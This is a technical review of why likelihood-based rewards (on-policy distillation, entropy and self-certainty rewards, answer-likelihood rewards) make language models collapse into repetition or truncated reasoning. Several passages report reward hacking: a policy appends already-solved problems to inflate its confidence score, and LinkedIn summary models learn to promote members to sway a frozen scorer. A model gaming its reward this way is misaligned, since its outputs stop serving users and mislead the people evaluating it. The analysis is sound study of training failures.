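In the successful run, the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was closely related to the student because its developers had trained it from the same model using reinforcement learning. Distillation closed most of the gap between the two, raising the student's accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%. The student's average response length fell from about 11,200 tokens to 9,700, and none of its responses were severely repetitive. Slightly more of them reached the length limit than before, but the teacher's did so at a similar rate.

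In this case, responses in the groups ranked higher by reward before training were more often correct and tended to be shorter, closer in length to the teacher's own. A reward of the same form, computed in the same way, therefore favoured good solutions from one student and repetitive loops from another.

*Mismatch Matters* tested the same two models and also found that distillation worked. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 45.7%, not far below the teacher's 49.2%. Average response length fell from about 12,500 tokens to 7,700, and only 4.2% of responses lacked a final answer in the required format.

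Cui and colleagues then tested whether the student had learned to solve new problems or had become more reliable on problems it could already solve. They sampled 256 responses to each of 90 AIME problems before and after training. The trained student did much better than the original with one attempt, but its lead shrank with more attempts and was gone by 256. Training raised the success rate on 90.6% of the problems the original student had solved at least once, and the average gain across those problems was 22.6 percentage points. With a different teacher, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, the success rate rose on 84.4% of them and the average gain was 14.7 points.

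For problems that only the trained student seemed to solve, the researchers drew another 768 responses from the original student and checked the solutions by hand. They found none that only the trained student could solve. The original student solved 73 of the 90 problems at least once, compared with 65 for the student trained with JustRL as the teacher and 63 for the one trained with DeepScaleR. These totals exaggerate the original student's advantage, because only it received the extra attempts.

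The collapsed run also made existing behaviour more common. The trained student's responses, including the loops, already had high likelihoods under the untrained student.

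## What causes the collapse into repetition?

Researchers have offered four explanations for why on-policy distillation sometimes ends in repetition. The teacher may give high scores to text it would never generate. The student and teacher may use different tokens to end a response, so that training teaches the student not to stop. The teacher's guidance may become unreliable after a mistake or late in a long response. Or the two models may reason so differently that the guidance doesn't help. More than one explanation is probably right. Different end tokens explain much of the problem in one widely studied pair of models, but some students still lost the ability to stop even after researchers corrected the mismatch.

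### Training without the overlong responses

If the teacher's scores reinforce bad text, keeping that text out of training should help even with the same teacher. Cui and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. In the "masked" runs, responses that reached the limit had no effect on the student's updates. The table shows average accuracy on the AMC 2023 and AIME 2024–2026 maths contests. Before distillation, the student scored 1.44%.

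| Teacher | All responses | Masked | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.16% | 13.24% | 3.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.41% | 10.92% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.49% | 13.07% | 2.58 |

With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, all the improvement came from the AMC problems, and accuracy fell slightly on two of the three AIME sets. With Qwen3-4B, the masked run behaved like the original run at first. As overlong responses accumulated, the original run collapsed and the masked run recovered, although only about 10% of its responses still contributed to training.

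Cui and colleagues also tried a student that had already been fine-tuned on the teacher's own solutions. It never collapsed, and it finished at 16.38%. It also started out more accurate, so the higher final score is not all due to avoiding the collapse.

Both experiments show that the collapse depends on which responses the student trains on, as well as on the teacher. They don't show why the student wrote overlong responses, because masking would help regardless of what stopped the student from finishing. Masking also misses loops that end by themselves. For example, one of the untrained student's highest-scoring responses consisted of ".slfwith" on 2,155 lines and ended after 6,465 tokens, well below the limit.

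### Predictable text is not always good text

Once a loop is under way, predicting another repetition is often correct, so the error may lie in how the reward uses the teacher's predictions. A token's conditional probability measures how well it fits the preceding text, but the reward treats this as a measure of the token's value. Fu and colleagues similarly point out that the method uses the teacher's probability for each token as a proxy for the quality of the whole response. If this is the problem, a more accurate teacher won't solve it. Without masking, Cui and colleagues' three teachers produced almost equally poor students, although the largest teacher had more than seven times as many parameters as the smallest.

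The earlier comparison of a looping student with a sensible one becomes even more lopsided with a measured penalty for staying in a loop. *Mismatch Matters* measured a median divergence of 0.0004 nats per token in one loop. Suppose a student incurs a penalty of 10 nats on entering a loop, because it chooses a token to which the teacher assigns very low probability, and 0.0004 nats for each later token. Over 1,000 tokens, its penalty totals 10.4 nats. Another student writes a sensible answer but differs from the teacher by 0.05 nats per token, for a total of 50 nats. The looping student has the lower total after about 200 tokens.

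### How training can lengthen a loop

If training credited each token with all the rewards that followed it, this calculation would favour entering the loop, because the first token of the loop would get a total of −10.4 and the first token of the honest answer −50. The usual simplified update ignores later rewards, so the first token of the loop gets −10 and the first honest token −0.05. This difference pushes the student away from the loop, so the simplified update gives some protection against entering loops.

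Loops can still grow, because students sometimes enter them and then train on the repeated text. Suppose that after each repetition the student continues the loop with probability 0.95, while the teacher would continue with probability 0.99. Continuing gets a reward of log(0.99/0.95), or about 0.04, and leaving gets log(0.01/0.05), or about −1.6. As the student moves towards the teacher's probabilities, its average loop grows from 20 repetitions to 100. Consistent with this account, Luo and colleagues found that repetitive tokens had higher rewards than other tokens throughout training.

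Longer loops also take up more of the student's training text. The student uses the same parameters at every position in the text, so learning to copy after 50 repetitions could make it more likely to copy after one. It would then be more likely to enter a loop, even though no update directly rewards entering one. This last step is plausible, but these studies did not test it separately.

The way developers average the loss can weaken the penalty for entering a loop. Cui and colleagues averaged over the tokens in each response and then over responses, so that long and short responses counted equally. As a result, the student learns less from the mistake that started a loop when the loop is longer. A penalty of 10 nats on one token adds 0.02 to the average for a 500-token response, but only 0.0012 for an 8,192-token response.

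### Two ways to end a response

A model ends a response by generating a special end token. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that students and teachers often differ in which end token they tend to use. Qwen3's base models use one that marks the end of a document, whereas the chat-tuned versions tend to use one that marks the end of a speaker's turn.

Suppose a student gives the end-of-document token a probability of 0.8. The teacher gives it 0.01 but gives the end-of-turn token 0.85. Both models predict that the response should end here, but the student's token gets a reward of log(0.01/0.8), or about −4.4. Training therefore makes the student less likely to produce the only end token it normally uses. It can't easily learn the other one, because it gets a reward only for tokens it samples. In the Qwen3 experiment, the student gave the teacher's most likely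 token a probability of about $10^{-11}$.

Yang and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base and tracked these probabilities at the last position of each response. The student's probability for its own end token fell from about 0.8 to almost zero, and responses grew longer until many reached the length limit. The student often reached the right answer early and then filled the remaining space with repetition.

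Allowing generation to stop at either token made almost no difference, because the rewards stayed the same. What worked was to treat all the end tokens as a single action, with probability

$$\bar\pi(\text{STOP}\mid s) = \sum_{e \in E} \pi(e \mid s)$$

where $E$ is the set of end tokens and $s$ is the text so far. In the example, ending the response now earns log(0.86/0.8), or about 0.07. Two other ways of matching the stopping probabilities worked about as well with Qwen3, and combining the tokens also shortened responses with Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The two Gemma models accepted the same list of end tokens but preferred different ones, so comparing their settings would not have revealed the problem. The correction had only modest effects on maths accuracy.

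This is strong evidence that end tokens cause much of the excess length, because the researchers changed only how training handled them. It also complicates Cui and colleagues' results, since their collapsed run used the same Qwen3 student and teacher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions probably taught the student the teacher's end token, which might be why it prevented the collapse.

### What the correction left behind

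Even with combined end tokens, responses became longer before they became shorter. The Llama student's responses also stayed well above the teacher's length.

The clearest exception came from K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from several stages of training. Yang and colleagues used the final model as the teacher and earlier checkpoints as students. The student from the end of pretraining already sampled the teacher's end token sometimes, so it learned to use that token without any correction. Later, its probabilities for both end tokens fell towards zero, and almost every response reached the length limit. Combining the tokens made this late collapse more gradual but did not prevent it. Students from later checkpoints did not collapse, with or without the correction.

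Yang and colleagues do not know what caused the late collapse. They do prove that ignoring future rewards weakens the pressure to stop. Let $p$ be the student's probability of stopping at some point. Let $C$ be the average future divergence over all its possible next tokens, counting zero for stopping. Compared with the exact gradient, the standard update gives the logit for stopping a push that is too small by

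$$p\,C \ge 0$$

If $p = 0.2$ and continuing leads to another 50 nats of divergence, then $C = 0.8 \times 50 = 40$ and the missing push is 8. If continuing leads to 1,000 looping tokens at 0.0004 nats each, then $C = 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ and the missing push is 0.064. Including future rewards would therefore encourage the student to end ordinary responses sooner but would hardly help it escape a loop. This is consistent with *MiniLLM*, which included future rewards and whose students drifted towards empty responses.

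### After a wrong turn

A student may also get poor guidance because its reasoning has already gone wrong. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* defines "prefix failure" as the point where the text so far contains errors and can't lead to the right answer unless the student retracts something. An ideal teacher would then raise the probability of a word such as "Wait", followed by a correction. But the teacher only scores the text the student has already written, which continues along the wrong path, so the teacher may favour "Wait" again at the next position. The student can therefore get many hints to start a correction without any guidance on how to finish it.

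This argument is theoretical, but a similar failure has occurred in practice. In *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?*, Chen, Yao and Kong (2026) distilled Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 into Qwen3-1.7B. After 16 updates, 38 to 46 of the student's 64 test responses reached the 4,096-token limit, depending on the training version, up from 3 before the updates. Most of the overlong responses were endless self-corrections ("Wait, no. Wait: ...") rather than exact loops. Prefix failure could explain this pattern, but nobody has tested the connection.

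The teacher's guidance also seems to get worse late in long responses. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* took student solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them at different points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000. In training runs with long responses, instability started at the ends of responses and spread towards their beginnings. Fu and colleagues also saw more extreme differences between the two models' log-probabilities at later positions.

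Length itself may not be the cause, because solutions that run beyond 16,000 tokens have often already gone wrong. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher became less accurate when it continued from longer parts of incorrect student solutions, but its accuracy stayed stable or improved with correct ones. These results suggest that errors matter more than length, although any solver would find it easier to finish a nearly complete correct solution than to rescue a wrong one. The teacher was also the same model as the student, with access to a reference solution, so a separate teacher might behave differently.

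One of Chen and colleagues' smaller experiments suggests that training on the later text contributes to overlong responses. They took answers that the student had got wrong and found the paragraph where its predictions differed most from the teacher's. Students trained only on the text before that paragraph reached the length limit on 13 of 256 test questions, compared with 11 for the untrained student. When training also included a continuation, they reached it on 25 to 33. The shorter texts gave the student less to learn from, which may explain part of the difference.

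Poor guidance after mistakes may help explain why a student starts to loop, but the near absence of a penalty once it is looping better explains why it continues.

### Different ways of reasoning

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* argues that distillation works only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways. It compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers with similar maths scores, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. One teacher was the chat-tuned Qwen3-4B, and the other was Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning. The second teacher's most probable next tokens initially overlapped more with the student's, and the student it trained became more accurate. The overlaps later converged, but the accuracy gap remained.

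End tokens may explain part of this result too. The second teacher came directly from a base model, so its most likely end token was probably the same as the student's, while the chat-tuned teacher's was not. The comparison therefore can't separate a difference in reasoning from a difference in how the models stop.

In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the match between models matters. They studied 17 student–teacher pairs, using models with 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. All the students had already had instruction or reasoning training, so disagreement over end tokens is less likely. For each pair, they measured what share of the 64 most probable next tokens the two models had in common.

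### Live or frozen responses

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether students do worse because they keep generating new training text as they change. They sampled one response to each problem from the untrained student and used this fixed set throughout training. They kept the teacher and the reward formula the same and recomputed the student's log-probabilities at every step.

By the end of training, students trained on frozen responses were more accurate than those trained on live ones in 14 of the 17 teacher-student pairs. The advantage tended to be larger when the two models' predictions overlapped less (correlation −0.73). When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 taught Qwen3-1.7B, the overlap was 62.5%, and the student's accuracy rose from 9.0% to 39.8% with frozen responses and to 26.2% with live ones. In a pair with 89.3% overlap, both methods reached 74.1%.

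Zhao and colleagues also switched some students from frozen to live responses partway through. In the pairs with low overlap, accuracy moved to about the level of students that had used live responses all along, which suggests that live sampling itself lowered accuracy in these pairs. Allowing longer live responses hurt a low-overlap pair but helped a pair with higher overlap. Responses written by the teacher worked less well than the student's frozen ones, so the benefit of frozen responses doesn't come simply from using a fixed set of texts.

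Training on frozen responses worked worse than training on live ones when the student was a base model, because the student's first attempts were too poor to learn from. The main comparisons also measured accuracy rather than repetition, so they show that live responses can harm a student, but not how often that harm involved loops.

Chen and colleagues' results show that collapse doesn't require live responses. Their student lost the ability to stop while training on a fixed set of responses, including in a version where the student had written all of the text. They used the same student and teacher as in Zhao and colleagues' 39.8% result, but the learning rate was three times as high. The test limit was also 4,096 tokens instead of about 32,000, so some of the overlong responses might have ended with a higher limit.

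Numerical precision also made a large difference. Chen and colleagues normally tested their students with 16-bit arithmetic, which rounded away most of the small changes that training had made to the weights. After four updates, the students reached the limit on 11 to 18 of 128 questions in 16-bit precision. In full 32-bit precision, the same students reached it on 76 to 92, compared with 9 for the untrained student. The students had therefore mostly lost the ability to stop, but the usual tests did not yet show it.

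## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own confidence?

In distillation, a second model helps to score the student's text. Some researchers instead reward the policy for being confident in its own responses, which requires no teacher, preference data or answer key. In short training runs, accuracy often rises almost as much as it does when the reward comes from checking answers. In longer runs, accuracy usually falls again, and responses become very short, repetitive or both.

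### Three measures of confidence

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability of the whole response, which favours short responses. A common variant is the average log-probability per token, which can favour predictable padding instead.

Negative entropy depends on the whole next-token distribution, not just on the token that the policy chose:

$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

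Self-certainty also depends on the whole distribution, but measures how far it is from uniform.

Probability and negative entropy reach their maximum whenever the policy always writes the same response to a prompt, whatever that response is. A policy that answers every question with "banana" gets the same perfect score as one that always gives the same correct proof. Unlike with a fixed scorer, the policy can make any text score well by becoming certain of it. The result of training therefore depends heavily on which responses the policy is already confident in.

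### Early gains

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao and colleagues trained models on 7,500 maths problems, rewarding some for self-certainty and others for correct answers, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows the models' accuracy on MATH test problems.

| Model | Before | Checked answers | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% |
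| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6% | 49.4% | 47.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2% | 37.4% | 37.2% |

The gains also carried over to programming. Rewarding self-certainty raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while rewarding correct maths answers lowered it to 8.5%. When Zhao and colleagues gave the same model random rewards, its performance got much worse, so training alone does not explain the improvement.

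Some of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. The smallest Qwen model at first answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and training on self-certainty greatly reduced it. The gains also came very early. After ten updates, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% on MATH, slightly above its final score. The version trained on checked answers was at 59.6% at that point and still improving. The Qwen2.5 runs lasted only about one pass through the data, or 58 updates for the two smallest models.

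Entropy rewards also work well at first. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems. With negative entropy as the reward, its accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps. With average log-probability as the reward, accuracy peaked at 15.1% after 50 steps. With rewards from running the code against tests, it reached 15.4% after 100 steps.

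### When confidence goes with correctness

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives two conditions for entropy rewards to help, according to the summary by Yang, Fu and colleagues in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). The starting model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question. Zhao and colleagues saw self-certainty rewards fail without these conditions. The rewards did not raise the near-zero accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Base, probably because that model had never learned the chat format. Incomplete questions in the training data could also push a model towards repetitive text.

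The second condition can hold for one problem but not another. In *Know When to Explore*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined Qwen2.5-7B's answers to two competition problems. On a problem the model solved in 20 of 32 attempts, the more confident solution was more concise. On a problem it never solved, a less confident attempt used a promising idea from number theory, while a more confident one used a brute-force search in code that would not run.

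The training results are consistent with the two selected examples, which are weak evidence on their own. Li and colleagues rewarded confidence on problems that the policy usually solved and penalised it on problems that the policy failed more than 40% of the time. Adding this to a reward for correct answers raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 2.9 percentage points. Always rewarding or always penalising confidence worked less well. The method needs an answer key to measure how often the policy fails, so it doesn't show that confidence works as a reward on its own.

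Confidence partway through a solution may be more informative. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) cut solutions at several points and measured how probable each candidate final answer was from there. In correct solutions, the eventual answer was the most probable from early on, while in wrong ones the most probable answer changed more and settled later. Training with a reward based on this pattern brought Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 51.2% on MATH, compared with 51.8% for a reward based on checking answers. The reward also included a bonus for less probable reasoning steps, so it did not simply encourage confidence.

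The early gains are surprising, because Zenn and Geiping found no consistent relationship between log-likelihood and correctness among several answers to the same question, which are the answers this kind of training compares. The gains may come partly from removing obvious faults, such as gibberish. Jin and colleagues' model also began with responses averaging about 7,300 tokens under a limit of 8,192, so many must have been cut off. A reward that shortened responses could raise accuracy just by letting the model finish its answers.

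Training also changes how well confidence tracks correctness. After Zhao and colleagues' short runs, self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better in the model trained on it than in the one trained on checked answers. Jin and colleagues found the reverse on code after 105 steps. Confidence had risen for both right and wrong solutions, and it separated them less well than in the model trained on test results. The different subjects and models could explain the conflicting results, but so could a signal that deteriorates as training goes on.

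### Short answers, loops and lost reasoning

He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings separately for each. Four were computed from the policy's probabilities, and the fifth was majority voting, which rewards a response if its final answer is the most common among several samples.

- Response probability led to overly brief answers.
- Negative entropy and average log-probability both led to repetitive padding.
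- Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. With majority voting, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the reward curve did not show the decline.

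One suggested explanation is that self-certainty is gentler than directly maximising probability because it compares each next-token distribution with a uniform one. A related explanation is that a policy can raise its self-certainty by making negligible tokens even less probable, which hardly changes what it writes. Majority voting ignores the wording, so repetitive output earns no reward unless it contains the most common answer.

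Zhao and colleagues saw the same kinds of failure on other models. With the summed log-probability as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's responses and accuracy both shrank rapidly. With the average log-probability, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote longer and longer responses until training became unstable. Negative entropy had the most extreme effect, with Qwen2.5-1.5B writing one character over and over, whatever the prompt, after a few updates. Qwen2.5-3B did not collapse this way. Over two passes through the data, it reached about the same peak accuracy with negative entropy as with self-certainty. Its accuracy then declined steadily with negative entropy as its responses grew longer, but stayed near the peak with self-certainty.

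Jin and colleagues found a different pattern on code. They tested self-certainty, negative entropy, average log-probability and the gap between the two most probable tokens. All four are averaged over the response, so shorter responses don't automatically score higher, but responses still shrank under all of them.

| Measure | Early in training | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Test results as reward, step 100 |
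|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |

The repetition ratio rose at least seventeenfold but remained small, so most of the damage probably came from lost reasoning rather than repetitive loops. Self-certainty did the least damage of the token-based rewards in He and colleagues' comparison but performed worst here, with accuracy falling to 9.3% by step 200, so the ranking of these rewards does not carry over from one model and subject to another.

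Similar rewards may have lengthened responses in one study and shortened them in another because the studies started from different models. A reasoning model's long responses contain many points where several continuations have similar probabilities. These points lower its average confidence, so dropping the deliberation raises the average and shortens the response. For a base model that already repeats itself, the easiest way to raise the average is to repeat itself more, which makes the response longer.

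Further training on test results only partly repaired the damage. After 40 steps of it, the model from step 50 of the self-certainty run scored 15.1%, about the same as a model trained on test results from the start, but the model from step 105 scored only 12.0%. In the negative-entropy run, the step 50 model recovered to 15.1% and the step 105 model to 14.8%, so a collapse in response length is not always permanent.

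### Gaming a frozen scorer

Zhao and colleagues also compared two runs, one in which the current policy computed self-certainty, as usual, and one in which a frozen copy of the starting model did. After about 100 updates, the policy with the frozen scorer learned to answer the question and then append another problem that it had already solved. The extra text was easy to predict, so it raised the average self-certainty. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed, while the run with the changing scorer remained stable.

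Zhao and colleagues conclude that an evolving scorer prevents this kind of reward hacking, but their own experiments with larger models make that doubtful as a general rule. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. Under their original settings, self-certainty training with the evolving scorer made this worse, and the run collapsed almost at once. They stabilised it with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples per problem. An evolving scorer can therefore reward much the same padding as a frozen one, and the comparison between them shows only that the evolving scorer avoided the problem in one setting.

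How training uses the score also matters. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's weights to increase self-certainty directly, instead of reinforcing high-scoring responses, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed.

### Scoring a known answer

When the reward is the likelihood of a known answer, the policy can't shorten or pad the scored text. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several versions of this reward on two models with 3 billion parameters. They used maths problems with short answers, as well as proofs and general instructions with long answers that no program could check. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH under greedy decoding and sampling, and its perplexity on the reference proofs.

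| Reward | MATH, greedy | MATH, sampled | Reasoning tokens, MATH | Perplexity, proofs | Reasoning tokens, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.1% | 10.8% | 327 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Checked answers | 42.7% | 41.4% | 321 | – | – |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2% | 41.4% | 314 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0% | 38.4% | 320 | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 299 | 3.04 | 9 |
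| None (supervised training, no reasoning) | 14.4% | 10.0% | 5 | 3.04 | 5 |

On short answers, all these rewards worked about as well as checking the answers, and none destroyed the reasoning. The log-probability reward did worse when the model sampled its answers, because that reward discourages overconfidence. Raising the right answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 increases the log-probability reward by 4.6 nats but a probability reward by only 0.0099. A model trained on log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one. A reward for the policy's own confidence has the opposite effect.

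On long answers, the model learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward, because the probability of any exact proof is practically zero. The log-probability reward improved predictions exactly as much as supervised training on the proofs, but it shortened the model's reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. The second model's reasoning (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) shrank from 226 tokens to 5.

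The gradient of the log-probability reward shows how this can happen:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^*|x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z|x) + \nabla \log\pi_\theta(a^*|x,z)\big]$$

The first term makes reasoning $z$ more probable when it supports the answer $a^*$. The second is ordinary supervised training on the answer, which raises the reward even if the reasoning contributes nothing. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also found that, before training, the correct answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer reasoning. The first term therefore pushed the model towards short reasoning from the start. The reasoning became shorter and then recovered its length when the task had short maths answers, but it never recovered when the answers were long.

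The model did predict unseen proofs better, so the likelihood was not anomalous. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues forced the reasoning to stay long, predictions got worse. They note that in an earlier study, training about ten times as long with a related reward eventually beat supervised training on long answers. More training may therefore make the reasoning useful.

Some versions of the reward can favor padded reasoning even though the answer is fixed. Yang and colleagues describe NOVER, which ranks pieces of reasoning by how predictable they make the reference answer. Its score is the answer's average negative log-probability divided by $1 + \log|z|$, where $|z|$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and lower is better. If the average is 1 nat, lengthening the reasoning from 100 to 1,000 tokens lowers the score from 0.18 to 0.13 without making the answer more predictable. NOVER gives a bonus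 for shorter reasoning, but only when the answer also becomes more predictable.

### Summaries written for the scorer

The clearest case of hacking with a fixed answer comes from LinkedIn. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to summarise what members are looking for in a job. A much larger frozen model read each summary with a job advert and predicted whether the member had applied. One version of the reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The other used the scorer's log-probabilities:

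$$R = \pm\,\big(\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})\big)$$

with a plus sign if the member had applied and a minus sign if not. The scored words are just "yes" and "no", so the policy could influence them only through the summary.

With the log-probability reward, the summaries began to promote the member. One described the member as "highly relevant to any job description" in several fields and called the relevance score "extremely high", but said little about the person's skills. With the correct-or-not reward, the summary of the same member listed skills, target roles and companies. An AI judge, whose ratings people then checked, scored the log-probability summaries at 84.7% for accuracy and 75% for conciseness, compared with 89.5% and 94% for the correct-or-not summaries. Both rewards used the same scorer, so the difference comes from rewarding the scorer's degree of confidence.

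Arora and colleagues explain that this reward favours whatever makes the scorer most confident, here the member's recent job searches, over subtler information. They also limited the reward to between −4 and 6, which may have contributed. Half the training examples were applications, so a summary that made the scorer almost certain of "yes" for every job would get 6 half the time and −4 the other half. That averages 1, compared with 0 for a summary that left the scorer undecided.

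### Sharpening or drift?

A confidence reward could ruin a policy in two ways. Sharpening makes the starting model's most likely responses even more likely. Drift moves the policy to text that the starting model would rarely write, where the scores may be meaningless.

He and colleagues argue that sharpening explains both the rise and the fall. They prove this most fully for majority voting. Fully optimising one round of rewards multiplies the odds of the most popular answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, and eventually approach 100%, whether or not it is correct. The proof assumes the most popular answer stays the same throughout. Responses that share this answer keep their relative probabilities, so loops don't follow from the theorem alone.

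A reward based on the policy's own summed log-likelihood leads somewhere more specific. With the usual KL penalty, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi(y|x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -(1-\beta)H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)]$$

If β is between 0 and 1, the first term is largest when the policy always gives the same response, and the second is largest when that response is the reference model's most probable one. The optimal policy therefore gives that response every time. The KL penalty determines which response the policy collapses to but does not prevent the collapse. Zhao and colleagues never set β above 0.01 in their self-certainty runs.

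He and colleagues observed sharpening directly by training a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In another test, they trained the model on six problems where the highest-scoring response was usually wrong, and its answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right. Those two answers had also become right when the model trained on the problems directly, so it was probably already close to solving them.

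Most of the collapses also seem to amplify behavior the models already showed. Qwen2.5-1.5B often repeated itself before entropy training reduced its output to one character, and Qwen2.5-7B was already adding unrelated problems to its answers. A more direct test would compute the likelihood of the collapsed policy's responses under the starting model. Cui and colleagues did this for distillation and found that even the loops had high likelihoods under the untrained student.

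Sharpening can still lead a policy to text unlike its training data, even when the scores contain no errors, because a model's most probable response may be one it almost never samples, such as an empty answer. The LinkedIn summaries are better evidence of drift. The scorer was a separate model that never changed, and the policy moved towards sales talk that was absent from the untrained model's summary of the same member.

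## Which safeguards keep these rewards usable?

Developers can keep the policy close to familiar text, limit how much any single score counts, retrain the scorer as the policy changes, or correct the score itself. The first three produce gains, but in distillation, much of the gain came from also training the student model on good text.

### Penalties and reference solutions

Luo and colleagues add two things to on-policy distillation in their stabilised version, Stable-OPD. A KL penalty discourages the student from moving away from a reference model, such as its own starting point, and each problem comes with a worked solution alongside the student's four attempts. The loss is

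$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is ordinary supervised training on the worked solutions. Like masking overlong responses or fine-tuning the student beforehand, this changes which text the student learns from.

Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose 7.2 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, from 28.9% to 36.1%, and 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter student. Repetition stayed near zero throughout training with one teacher, but with another, repetition and truncation rose gradually towards the end, so a longer run might still have collapsed.

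The penalty did little by itself. In a separate comparison, ordinary distillation scored 28.0%, adding the penalty raised this to 29.7%, and then adding the worked solutions raised it to 35.7%. No distillation run used the solutions without the penalty, so their effects may depend on each other. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, and Luo and colleagues had removed the incorrect ones, which gave the student information that the teacher's log-probabilities did not contain. But fine-tuning on all the solutions without distillation reached only 31.9%, so the teacher's signal also helped.

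### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty measures the average change in a policy, so a huge change to very few responses can incur only a small penalty. Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A new policy raises the total probability of rewards above one million to one in 100,000 and otherwise stays the same. Its average reward rises by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, and almost all its responses are exactly as good as before. If the chance of a reward above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

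*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in real quality. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential.

Tests of two explicit reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, mostly found light-tailed rewards. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a normal distribution, although the larger model's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify. A direct search for high-scoring text found a response that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. That response was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible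 texts, so it can't rule out worse cases.

Kwa and colleagues did not test likelihood-derived rewards, but a short argument settles the matter for the implicit reward. Over the reference model's own responses, the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ averages at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can exceed $e^u$ no more than a fraction $e^{-u}$ of the time, so

$$P_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(r(x,y)\ge t\big) \le e^{-t/\beta}$$

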